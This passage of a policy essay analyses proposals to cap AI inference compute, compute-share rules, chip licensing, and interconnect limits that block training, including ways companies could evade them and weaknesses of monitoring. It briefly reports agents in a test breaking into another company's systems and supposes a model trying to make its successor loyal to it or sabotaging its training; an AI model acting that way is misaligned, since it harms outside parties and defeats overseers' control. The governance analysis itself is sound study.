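The limit on Output Compute also restricts how long a group of copies can work without human input. Suppose training used 9 × 10^26 operations. A group running at the full 10^20 FLOP/s would use up the remaining 10^26 in less than twelve days, and could then produce nothing more until a person changed its input enough to cut the graph. A single copy running at 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s would take about 200,000 years to reach the same point.

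Some of the wording would cause trouble in a law because Aguirre does not specify whether an output is a token, a reply or a finished task, and the formula is very sensitive to this. For example, a group of copies might use 10^21 operations over an hour to write a report, an average of about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If another copy reads the report and answers a question one second later, its Output Compute jumps by 10^21 in that second. That is ten times the limit, although no machine ran anywhere near that fast. Averaging the rate over a fixed period would solve this, but someone would have to choose the period.

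"Significant change" is vague too. A company could have employees edit the messages that pass between two groups of copies, then claim that each group should count separately. If the employees understood the messages, this would serve Aguirre's aim of keeping people able to follow what AI systems do. But an employee who altered a sentence in each of a thousand messages a day would be there only to satisfy the rule.

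### Whole clusters or linked computation

As a shortcut for calculating the rate, Aguirre says that the Inference Compute Rate of a steadily running model is approximately the total speed of the cluster that runs it. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* attributes 480,000 H100-equivalents to running OpenAI's models in 2025. Their combined speed is nearly five times the cap, so if they counted as a single cluster, OpenAI would have had to switch off about four fifths of them.

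The shortcut works if everything the machines do feeds into one chain of outputs, but it contradicts the definition when a cluster serves many unrelated users. A cluster with a million customers does a million mostly separate jobs, each with its own causal graph and a rate of perhaps 10^13 FLOP/s. If only linked computation counts, OpenAI could keep adding chips to run any number of separate chats. The cap would apply only to copies that exchange information, directly or through something they all read.

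Aguirre's proposal would thus either shut down most of OpenAI's service or leave it unaffected, depending on how a regulator read it. He describes the limit as applying to a system "of connected neural networks and other software", which suggests linked computation, but he explains the reporting threshold as a number of H100s doing inference, which suggests total computation. Linked computation fits his purpose better, because unrelated requests from many users do not combine into a superintelligence.

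A company could probably avoid the whole-cluster limit by dividing its hardware. Five separate clusters of 96,000 H100s would each comply, and customers would hardly notice, since serving each customer takes only a few chips at a time. To prevent this, the law would have to count all of a company's chips together, which Aguirre does not propose.

Even strangers' sessions can occasionally change one another's output, because chips round numbers as they calculate and the order in which a chip adds them can depend on how many sessions share the batch. A regulator would surely ignore this, but the definition requires a clear reason to treat two computations as independent, so the rule should include an exception for this effect.

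### How many copies fit under the cap

The number of copies that could run is the hardware's useful operations per second divided by the number each copy needs. A copy of GPT-5 writing 50 tokens a second needs between 5 × 10^12 and 3 × 10^13 useful operations a second, at the estimated 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Hardware with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s does between 5 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^19 useful operations a second, at the 5 to 30% utilisation assumed earlier for OpenAI.

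| Share of peak speed doing useful work | 100 billion operations per token | 600 billion operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000,000 copies | about 170,000 copies |
| 30% | 6,000,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |

If the cap applies to whole clusters, these are the limits for one cluster. If it applies to linked computation, they are the largest groups that could work together, and the cap doesn't limit the number of groups.

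The table assumes that the regulator counts peak speed, as the shortcut implies. But the definition of Output Compute refers to computations that actually take place, and a regulator who counted only those would allow between 3.3 million and 20 million copies. Under that count, OpenAI would have been just over the cap in 2025 instead of nearly five times over it, because its hardware performed an estimated 10^25 operations a day, or about 1.2 × 10^20 a second on average.

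Aguirre's own figures imply far fewer copies. He calculates that the original GPT-4 needed 560 trillion operations per token, or about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s at seven tokens a second, the speed he thinks keeps up with human thought. The cap would then allow only about 30,000 copies. But at two operations per weight, the model would have to use 280 trillion weights for every token, which is not credible. The figure was probably meant to be 560 billion. He also gives a lower estimate of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, from an Nvidia brochure about Llama 405B. Even this is about 50 times the arithmetic that a model of that size needs, perhaps because it reflects the hardware in use rather than the operations performed.

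If his estimate for o3 uses the same figure for compute per token, it is also too high, and the cap would allow many systems that reason as hard as o3 did. An error this large matters because the proposal's main term is a single number.

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would not restrict the groups of agents that companies are known to have run. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that METR found exchanging messages during a test in July 2026 would have needed less than 1% of it, even at the highest compute per token and the lowest utilisation in the table. Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents would have needed at most 18%. In the *AI 2027* scenario, however, the leading company runs its AI researchers on about 900,000 H100-equivalents by late 2027, which is nine times the cap, and those researchers would presumably share their results. Aguirre's limit would interrupt the kind of runaway research he fears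 if it were still in place at the right level by then.

The cap would do little to stop a single copy from running too fast for people to follow. A copy running at 100 times his figure for human thought would write 700 tokens a second. With 600 billion operations per token and 5% utilisation, it would need less than a ten-thousandth of the cap. A regulator would need a separate limit on the speed of each copy to protect the chief executive in his illustration.

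### Licences, speed limits and permitted connections

Aguirre proposes to enforce the limits through the chips. Every chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages, much as a phone does to prove that it is running approved software. The chip would take instructions from an outside "governor", by default the company that sold it.

Under a metered licence, the governor permits a chip to do a fixed amount of training or inference, measured in hours, operations or possibly tokens. When the chip has used up the licence, it must stop until it receives another. Several governors could share control. If five of seven must sign each licence, any three can stop the chips by refusing.

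A licence for 8.6 × 10^24 operations a day would hold a system to an average of 10^20 a second. But an owner with 24 times as many chips as that rate requires could spend the whole day's licence in an hour, at 24 times the speed limit. Licences therefore need to be small and frequent. They also let the governor stop the model almost at once by withholding the next licence. However, a fault in the licensing system could cut off every hospital or business that relies on the model.

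Aguirre suggests that a governor could impose a speed limit on a model by restricting which chips can connect, or by "more sophisticated means" that he does not describe. Restricting connections would help because a copy runs more slowly when fewer chips share its weights.

Aguirre's lists of permitted connections would work the same way on a larger scale. Each chip would carry a list of other chips and could exchange data only with those. If no listed group had more computing power than 100,000 H100s, no tightly connected computation could exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. Aguirre points out that training a large model needs very fast connections between chips, so the lists should work against oversized training runs.

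They would be much less effective against copies that cooperate by writing to each other. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces only about 200 bytes a second, which any ordinary internet connection can carry, so two groups on separate lists could coordinate through email or a shared file. A governor could block this only by extending the lists to ordinary network traffic, but customers need that traffic to reach the model.

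Aguirre says oversight could be limited to telemetry, meaning automatic reports from the hardware, with no direct access to data or models. Telemetry can show how many operations each chip performed, which is enough to enforce a limit on whole clusters. Because it cannot show which copy read another copy's work, a regulator enforcing a limit on linked computation would also need records of where each copy's inputs came from, including web pages other copies may have written. The verified totals Aguirre wants attached to outputs would have to be calculated from such records. His claim that compute can be audited with "relatively little ambiguity" is reasonable for counting operations on chips, but much too optimistic for tracing which computations contributed to an output.

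### From American rules to an international agency

Aguirre proposes reaching an enforceable limit in stages. The United States government would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover companies that are based in the country, do business there or use chips made there. The government would press other countries to do the same and could lift the pause if they refused. This stage would not limit the running of models.

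Within about a year, the United States would require developers to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chip companies would have to build in the governor's controls, and any fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission to keep computing. The licensing system would report the total computation to a government agency, which could compare it with the registered runs.

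The United States, China and any other countries that manufacture advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would impose the same rules on their own chip companies and help one another manage AI, while export controls would restrict the supply of advanced chips to countries that stayed out. In the final stage, chips would also report directly to the international agency, and each member country would write the agreed limits into law.

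The chip supply chain makes this plan somewhat plausible. Aguirre notes that one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and only a few companies design them. Computer makers already sell machines with capacity that they can unlock remotely. He believes that existing chips have the features needed for a first version, although lasting security would require new designs. The weak point is the agreement between the United States and China, because he thinks each would have to decide independently that superintelligence is too dangerous to build.

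### How a fixed cap loosens

Even if governments agreed on a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, it would restrict AI less each year as developers learned to get the same performance from less computation. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured this trend using the prices companies charge to run models. They found that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To remove those effects, they looked only at open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an efficiency improvement of about threefold a year.

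At that rate, the cap would allow nine times as many copies with a given capability after two years. The estimate is uncertain, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes a figure of 3.22-fold a year from the same line of research, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. That figure is based on a test of graduate-level science questions, and the paper notes that the result depends strongly on which score one chooses. If the cap allows 1 million copies at the start, the figures are as follows.

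| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold | 1.5 million | 2.4 million | 5.6 million |
| 3.22-fold | 3.2 million | 10 million | 108 million |
| 6.75-fold | 6.8 million | 46 million | 2.1 billion |

Prices are an imperfect measure of computation, and the trend may not last four years. But even the slowest rate more than doubles the number of copies in two years. The more serious effect for Aguirre's purpose is that a capability level that now needs 10^21 FLOP/s may later need only 10^20.

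A fixed cap could become tighter for the newest models while allowing more and more copies of older ones. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running frontier models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. If the computation behind each task also rose threefold a year, then after two years the cap would allow the newest models to do only a ninth as many tasks.

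Aguirre answers that the international agency could lower the limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if members agreed that this was safe. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the agency would have to cut the limit from 10^20 to about 10^19 FLOP/s after two years to keep capability constant. After a little over four years, the limit would reach 10^18, the level at which Aguirre wanted developers only to start reporting. The agency would then have to police clusters of about 1,000 H100s, which are far more common than clusters of 100,000.

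Members would also argue about the size of each cut. After two years, the estimates above would justify a new limit anywhere between 2.2 × 10^18 and 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a nineteenfold difference. Countries whose companies had just paid for large clusters would have strong reason to prefer the higher figure. A treaty could reduce these disputes by lowering the limit automatically each year unless members voted otherwise, but members would still have to agree on the rate in advance.

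Aguirre concedes much of this. He cites research showing that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and says that if the most capable AI systems improved as quickly, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". A threefold annual improvement would be faster still. He also expects faster hardware to let smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps individual chips, reach the limit. Compute might even stop being a useful measure of risk, in which case regulators would have to assess what each system can do. He defends the caps as a way to gain time and control while they last.

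He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance, and admits that at the national level the plan would look a lot like nationalising computation. He prefers this to a government taking over the most powerful AI software. Lowering the cap would make the objection harder to answer, because each cut would bring more universities and smaller companies under the governor's control.

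## A proposed minimum share of compute for serving customers

A government could also leave the total amount of computation alone and tell AI companies how to divide it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes such a rule. Each company that develops the most capable models would have to use at least, say, 70% of its compute for external inference, meaning running models for customers. At least 25% would go to safety research that the company publishes. That would leave at most 5% for everything that makes its models more capable, including training, experiments and the copies that work as AI researchers.

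The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, mainly wants to reduce the risk that people lose control of AI. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. The group spent most of a week writing its proposals and calls them tentative, so the percentages are only examples.

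A floor of 100% would pause the training of new models, because a company could only run its existing models for customers or leave its chips idle. It could still stockpile training data beforehand, and its engineers could keep making inference cheaper. The group sees this version as a stopgap that a government could impose with almost no preparation.

### What auditors would check

Outside auditors, with about as much access as a trusted employee, would check that the computation a company reports as external inference really serves customers. The AI Futures Project thinks that staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

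The main loophole is that customers' copies can produce training data. A developer could have an outside firm run its model on thousands of problems, grade the answers and send them back. This would count as external inference, but it would help build the developer's next model. The developer could also train on records of ordinary customers' sessions. The proposal therefore bans companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data.

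These bans might not be enough. Two rival developers could rent each other's models to write research code, and each would count the other as a customer. Whether the bans covered this would depend largely on whether code counts as "data". A rule could exclude sales between frontier developers, but start-ups that do AI research and publish their methods would still count as customers.

Auditors would also need to know whose chips count toward the floor. Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models might add a quarter to OpenAI's computing power. If the service counted, OpenAI could keep 37.5% of its own chips for itself instead of 30%. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from this service since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, which makes it harder to treat the service as OpenAI's. But if the service didn't count,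 many copies of OpenAI's models would run outside the rule.

Auditors would check the 25% for safety research only by confirming that the company had published its code and results. They would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, since many projects do both. A company that used this share to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors could use for free. But full publication might lead researchers to avoid using the company's best models and real production code, for fear of leaking them. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at about 5%, allowing some exceptions for secrets such as a model's architecture, and raising the share once the arrangement works.

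### Fewer internal copies, more external ones

Scaling Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers gives a rough idea of what each proposed share would allow if it were used only to run copies.

| Use of OpenAI's 2025 compute | Share | Digital workers it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Running models, as estimated | 44% | 7 million |
| Training and experiments, as estimated | 56% | 9 million |
| Customers, under the rule | 70% | 11 million |
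| Published safety research, under the rule | 25% | 4 million |
| Capabilities research, under the rule | 5% | 0.8 million |

The rule would therefore cut the largest possible workforce for capabilities research by about nine tenths and raise the capacity for customers by 60%. Anthropic would have to change more than OpenAI. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so a 70% floor would require it to multiply that share by at least 2.6.

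The rule might not reduce the number of AI researchers at all. At the speeds assumed earlier for OpenAI, 5% of the hardware Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could run about 550,000 streams. The 30,000 agents on its main internal platform would need only about 6% of that allowance, or somewhat more if they work with long documents. The company would be much shorter of compute for training and for the agents' experiments. The agents would spend more time waiting for results, and Anthropic might well decide it had too many agents.

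The amount of compute in a fixed share also grows with the total. If OpenAI's computing power grew seventeenfold again over two years, 5% of the new total would equal 85% of the company's total in December 2025. Each extra chip for capabilities research would require the company to buy 19 others and use 14 of them to serve customers. This makes research expensive, but it also gives a company that wants to do more research a reason to run more copies for customers.

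Customers might not want that much inference. The proposal does not say whether idle chips count as part of a company's compute, though its description of the 100% floor implies that they don't. Suppose a company has a million chips and enough customers for 300,000. If idle chips don't count, it could use about 130,000 for its own work and would have to switch off the other 570,000. Most companies would presumably cut their prices before doing that. They could also give each customer a larger model or longer reasoning, which would increase external computation by a larger proportion than the number of external copies.

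### Why favour deployment?

One advantage of this requirement is that companies could still earn revenue from their chips by serving customers, whereas most ways of slowing AI development leave expensive chips idle. Companies would probably resist a minimum share less than an order to shut down data centres, and the public would keep benefiting from existing models.

The other argument is about who gets access first. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that it would be much better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last. They are now doing the opposite. A company that automates its own research may soon have much better AI than anyone outside it, before the public or the government understands what has changed. If millions of customers use the same systems, outsiders can see what the systems do, and no single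 company has a huge workforce of AI experts to itself.

A floor on external inference does not guarantee that customers get a company's best model, since the company could serve them an old one and save its best for the 5% left for internal use. Another option from the AI Futures Project would let companies use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. If a company finished a model in January, it could sell access immediately but could not use the model for its own research until October. In the meantime, the public would have better AI than the company's researchers were using.

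This rule sets no limit on copies of either kind, so a company could run as many older copies on its research as its hardware allowed. Auditors would have to judge whether a copy's work counted as AI research, which is harder than adding up computation, especially if the rule exempted testing and safety work. However, the rule would stop two rivals from exchanging copies of their newest models for research, and it would delay the point at which a model could sabotage its successor's training.

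### How much research would slow down

The AI Futures Project modelled the 70% and 25% floors starting from a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Team members' median forecasts for reaching it range from 2027 to 2030. The model assumes that published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, for an effective total of 10%. For OpenAI in 2025, that would have meant cutting research compute by more than four fifths.

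The group concludes that most of the extra time from a constant share comes while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the AIs themselves can help with safety research. The nine-month rule instead allows faster progress at first and slows it more at high levels of capability. A government could also raise the floors over time. Under the proposal, it would measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the percentages if progress is too fast.

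It would have to adjust them fairly often. If a company's hardware grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's total, its capabilities research would regain its old amount of compute within about a year and a half. The research may need more compute by then, so it might not return to its old pace.

The United States could not slow down alone forever. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead over China is four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and methods. Running more copies for customers would shorten that time somewhat, since competitors can train their own models on the answers.

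If the government had competent assessors, the group would prefer a limit on risk over both compute shares and the nine-month rule. In its example, each company would have to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below about 1% a month. If a company caught its model trying to make the next model loyal to the current one, this limit would give the company a strong reason to withdraw the copies. A 70% floor would instead give it a reason to keep them running, because running fewer external copies would reduce the compute it was allowed to use for its own work.

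### Jobs and misuse

The floor does not cap external copies, which compete with workers outside the AI industry. A company forced to find customers for 60% more inference would probably lower its prices, and some employers would then replace people sooner. Kokotajlo's preferred order of automation has this consequence by design. The AI Futures Project wrote these proposals to reduce existential risk, though it mentions job loss and misuse in a footnote as further reasons for pacing AI development.

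A government could combine a minimum share with a tax on inference, but the tax would discourage the customers companies need to meet the minimum. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge that customers would pay when they buy a model's output. They fear that automation will lower living standards and shrink the tax base, and they compare the danger to the 40 years of stagnant wages during the first industrial revolution. Their tax would raise money where people use AI, even if the model runs in another country. Hanson's tax on copies of uploads had a similar purpose.

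The effect on misuse is less clear. Extra capacity adds little to the risk that somebody gets help with a weapon, since a few copies may be enough. Cheap copies might be more useful for large-scale fraud or hacking. A company struggling to reach 70% would also have less reason to turn away suspicious customers.

Some of the worst behaviour so far has come from copies used internally. In OpenAI's July 2026 test, some of the roughly 1,200 agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A minimum share of compute for customers would not have prevented that test, because running 1,200 agents takes very little hardware.

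### Deployed copies in *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026, a month before its American proposals, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation written as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Their summary of the interview also includes a near-term rule that allocates 80% of compute to customers and 20% to research and development.

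The agreement depends on knowing where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. The governments would move these chips to data centres that inspectors from both countries could audit, and inspectors at the factories would make sure that new chips went to the same places. The remaining 1.5% of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 would be 240,000, enough for about 3.5 million digital workers at GPT-5's level.

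Plan A permits an enormous number of copies within the audited data centres. The two governments gradually raise a ceiling on model capability, then stop in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. By then, "millions to billions" of such AIs are working, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Rodriguez and Cox report that their population doubles once or twice a year.

The plan does cap hardware. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes a passage in which the member countries limit growth in the production of robots and computing power to fourfold a year and companies trade permits. This limit is higher than the 3.3-fold annual growth in total AI computing capacity since 2022. It restricts companies in the story only because AI and robots could otherwise build factories even faster. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents.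 At GPT-5's efficiency, that much computing power could run about 73 billion digital workers, though expert-level models may each need much more computation.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes separate caps on inference for different levels of user privacy. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run models for consumers with a guarantee that the operator keeps no record of the conversation. Another 100 million could offer a weaker, probabilistic version of that guarantee, and 100 billion could run models with no such guarantee. The first cap would allow only about 1.5 million digital workers at GPT-5's level. It is the closest Plan A comes to a tight limit on running copies, and it applies only to copies that nobody can check afterwards.

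### Objections to so many copies

One commenter on *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to the scenario, argues that a society running millions of very intelligent agents will lose control of them whatever its rules. A member of the team asked who would build superintelligence in that case. Legal research would be transparent and heavily regulated. A secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal, and monitoring would make it hard for the project to use legally deployed AIs as researchers. The team estimates about a 10% chance that such a project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens by then.

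This is a good answer to the fear that somebody will secretly build a smarter AI, but it does less to answer the commenter, who thinks the legal copies are already dangerous enough. Plan A relies on monitoring and secure data centres to control those copies. It is uncertain whether that would work for billions of AIs, and Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts the plan.

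Another commenter, replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement, wants to ban new models but let companies keep running the ones already in wide use. He doubts that those could contribute to a loss of control, however people combined them. He cares much less about the number of copies than about which model is copied. A contributor to the project prefers heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, which he thinks might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Those restrictions would limit the number of copies far more than Plan A does.

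Monitoring so many copies also raises concerns about surveillance. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes Plan A's aim of narrowing the gap between the AI that companies use internally and what they offer the public, but objects that governments could read almost everything that passes through a model. If business, engineering and politics all depend on AI, that would include nearly everything people do. A government could also keep the monitoring and drop the privacy guarantees. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private inference, and that he expected worse surveillance under most alternatives.

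Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the chip rules to the American system for addictive medicines, which requires factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The comparison suits the rules about who owns chips, but not inspections that involve reading customers' exchanges with a model, since pharmacy inspectors don't read what patients tell their doctors. More private inference would ease this objection but make it harder to notice copies doing forbidden research.

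Even with a well-monitored deal, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and everyone lives partly on a "citizens' dividend" from the proceeds of AI. *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that the caps would come in time to soften the shock. Its author's median forecast for a large employment shock without regulation is 2031, a year before the scenario's robot cap. The dividend addresses the loss of income if governments pay it, but the plan would do little for workers who lose their jobs before the payments begin.

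The hardware that serves all these customers is also a danger if the deal fails. Critics call it "dry tinder", because companies could switch it from inference to training and race to superintelligence with far more computing power than they had before the agreement. The August proposal carries the same risk on a smaller scale, since a company that had obeyed the 5% limit could increase its research compute twentyfold when the rule ended.

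As a safeguard, Plan A would make the United States and China each able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that neither government would readily give a rival that much power over its economy, particularly when experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI project had begun. *Plan A by AI 2040* is less concerned that the data centres could fuel a renewed race, because it expects researchers to learn how to make AI safer during the years of delay.

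## Network limits that block training and allow inference

Any rule that lets companies run models but restricts training, such as the AI Futures Project's minimum share for customers, requires a way to tell the two apart. Auditors can read records and interview staff, but the network between the chips offers a physical check. Chips working on a large training run exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips running separate copies exchange almost none. A regulator who slowed the links between groups of chips could therefore make large training runs impractical while barely affecting inference. Because separate copies need so little communication, they are also much harder to control than training runs.

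### Why training needs fast links

Most large training runs use data parallelism. The developer loads the same model onto many groups of chips and gives each group different text. Each group uses its text to calculate gradients, which are the changes each weight needs. The groups then average their gradients, make the same change to the weights and start on the next batch. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), developers have traditionally connected these chips with very fast networks inside a single cluster.

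*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates the network traffic from training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. It assumes pods of 128 H100s each. At two bytes per gradient, each pod must send about 810 gigabytes after every batch and receive the same amount back. A batch takes 6.2 seconds, so each pod needs a bandwidth of about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

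A pod that runs the model for users only has to receive their text and send replies. Using Meta's speed figures, Scher and Thiergart estimated that the pod could read about 40,000 tokens a second. Each token takes 17 bits to send, so the incoming text would take 85 kilobytes a second. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much. The pod writes more slowly than it reads, so the replies would take about 17 kilobytes a second.

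The ratio depends on the model and the chips. A similar calculation for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, gives roughly 10^11 bytes a second for training and 10^6 for inference, a ratio of 100,000. It assumes newer chips, which process far more text. In both calculations, the difference is so large that it would remain even if the estimates had big errors.

Inference also needs far fewer chips in one place. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a handful of racks could hold eight sets of weights for a trillion-parameter model, each serving 64 requests at a time, which makes 512 copies if each request counts as one. The paper assumes 8,000 racks for training a model of the same size.

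Suppose a company has 100 hidden sites with 100 chips each. Without fast links between the sites, it can't use the 10,000 chips for an ordinary large training run, but it can run about as many copies of a model as it could if all the chips were in one building. If inspectors find and close 90 of the sites, the other ten can still run a tenth of the copies. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training can concentrate on large clusters, but to enforce a strict cap on copies, they would have to find nearly every chip.

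Training is also becoming easier to spread across data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports that several companies already train across more than one, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, and predicts that power shortages will encourage more of this. But developers still have to keep all the sites working on the same set of weights, which is unnecessary for inference copies that do separate jobs.

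### A cap on traffic between pods

Scher and Thiergart suggest fast links within each pod and very slow ones between pods. A switch would set each pod's outside connection to either a normal speed, such as 400 gigabits a second, or about 1 megabit a second. Inspectors could confirm the setting with visits and security cameras, without seeing the weights, the code or the customers' text. The idea resembles Aguirre's lists of permitted connections, except that all pods could still exchange data slowly.

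The proposed limit of 1 megabit, or 125 kilobytes, a second leaves a safety margin against training methods that need less bandwidth. Researchers have found ways for pods to train separately for 100 steps or more before combining their results, and to compress the gradients more than a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart multiplied the two savings, which they admit is rough, and concluded that training might need only 13 megabytes a second per pod. Their limit is about 100 times lower, so it should still slow such a run by about the same factor.

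They also considered training in which each pod holds only some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next pod. At 125 kilobytes a second, a suitable model could process about 12.5 tokens a second. Even if compression raised that rate a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

At a limit this low, loading the Llama model onto a pod for inference would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

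The limit of 125 kilobytes a second would not restrict the number of copies. At 17 bits per token, it allows about 59,000 tokens a second, the output of nearly 1,200 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. On Meta's figures, the pod's chips could run only about 160 such copies. A regulator could lower the limit until it affected the amount of text leaving the pod, but the amount of text is a poor measure of the number of copies inside, because a copy can reason for an hour and then send a one-line answer.

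Making the pods smaller would hinder training more, but it would also limit the size of the models the data centre could run. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on a server with eight H100s. Scher and Thiergart note that a data centre with pods of only four chips and slow links between pods could not run large models efficiently. It could still run many copies of small models.

### The interconnect experiment

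*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, July 2026) tested the idea on real chips. Scher supervised the project for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely.

The two researchers rented two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, an older chip than the H100. An ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet cable connected the servers. A program on each server recorded how much data the server sent and received, and an alarm went off if the traffic rose above 1 megabyte a second, which is eight times the limit Scher and Thiergart suggested.

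Two of the workloads were ordinary training runs. One trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, for 400 steps, and the other trained a smaller Mixtral model that uses only some of its weights for each token. A third run used DiLoCo, a published training method that requires little communication between servers. Each server trained on its own for 500 steps before the two combined their results. The inference workloads produced text, images and five-second videos.

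| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2–3 gigabytes a second |
| Low-communication training | none most of the time, with bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second |
| Text from Llama 2 70B | about 10 kilobytes a second |
| Images, one every two seconds | peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Short videos | less than for images |

The alarm detected all the training runs. The low-communication method cut the total data sent from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still far above the threshold.

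Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that the training runs could not finish in a reasonable time if the threshold were a hard limit. They don't report a measured slowdown, and the "100x" in their discussion is only an example, but their traffic figures allow a rough estimate. Moving 10 terabytes takes about an hour and a half at 2 gigabytes a second, and nearly four months at 1 megabyte a second. The delay for the low-communication run would be much shorter, since it sent a hundredth as much data.

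The limit should have little effect on inference once the model is running. Generating text used about 1% of the allowance. Generating images came closer to the limit, and at the stricter limit of 1 megabit a second the servers would have had to produce them more slowly. Loading the model went over the limit, as expected. Llama 2 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so loading it at 1 megabyte a second would take about 39 hours.

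Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest several ways to deal with loading model weights, such as an exception for rare bursts, or a server that inspectors trust to check the weights before passing them on. The server could help a regulator track copies, because it would show how many pods had loaded each model. The regulator would still have to estimate how many copies each loaded set of weights was serving.

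The experiment used only four chips. Companies often use dozens to serve one large model and divide the work among them in several ways at once, which could change the traffic. The test also left out common methods of speeding up inference and the many small experiments that take up much of a developer's computing power. The monitor did not cover every connection, and it took readings only every 15 seconds, which was too infrequent to show individual bursts of training traffic.

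Security is a bigger problem because the monitoring software ran on the machines being inspected, so their owner could falsify the results. The researchers consider their version unsuitable for real enforcement and call for more secure equipment. They report that another group, Amodo, has built a prototype that limits traffic with separate network processors.

Even a secure network limit would show only roughly what the chips were doing. It could not distinguish inference on one model from inference on another, or prevent small training runs within a pod. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend combining several independent checks, including monitoring devices, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They expect that determined states could get around the technical checks until researchers substantially improve those checks. The checks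 that rely on people are closer to ready, though it is unclear how well they would work.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

Network limits are one of the tools in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades, but lets people keep using existing models.

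The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. This is less than the 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to disclose their code and data, then get approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

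Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a facility that inspectors can monitor. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are, while some smaller clusters would have to move. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

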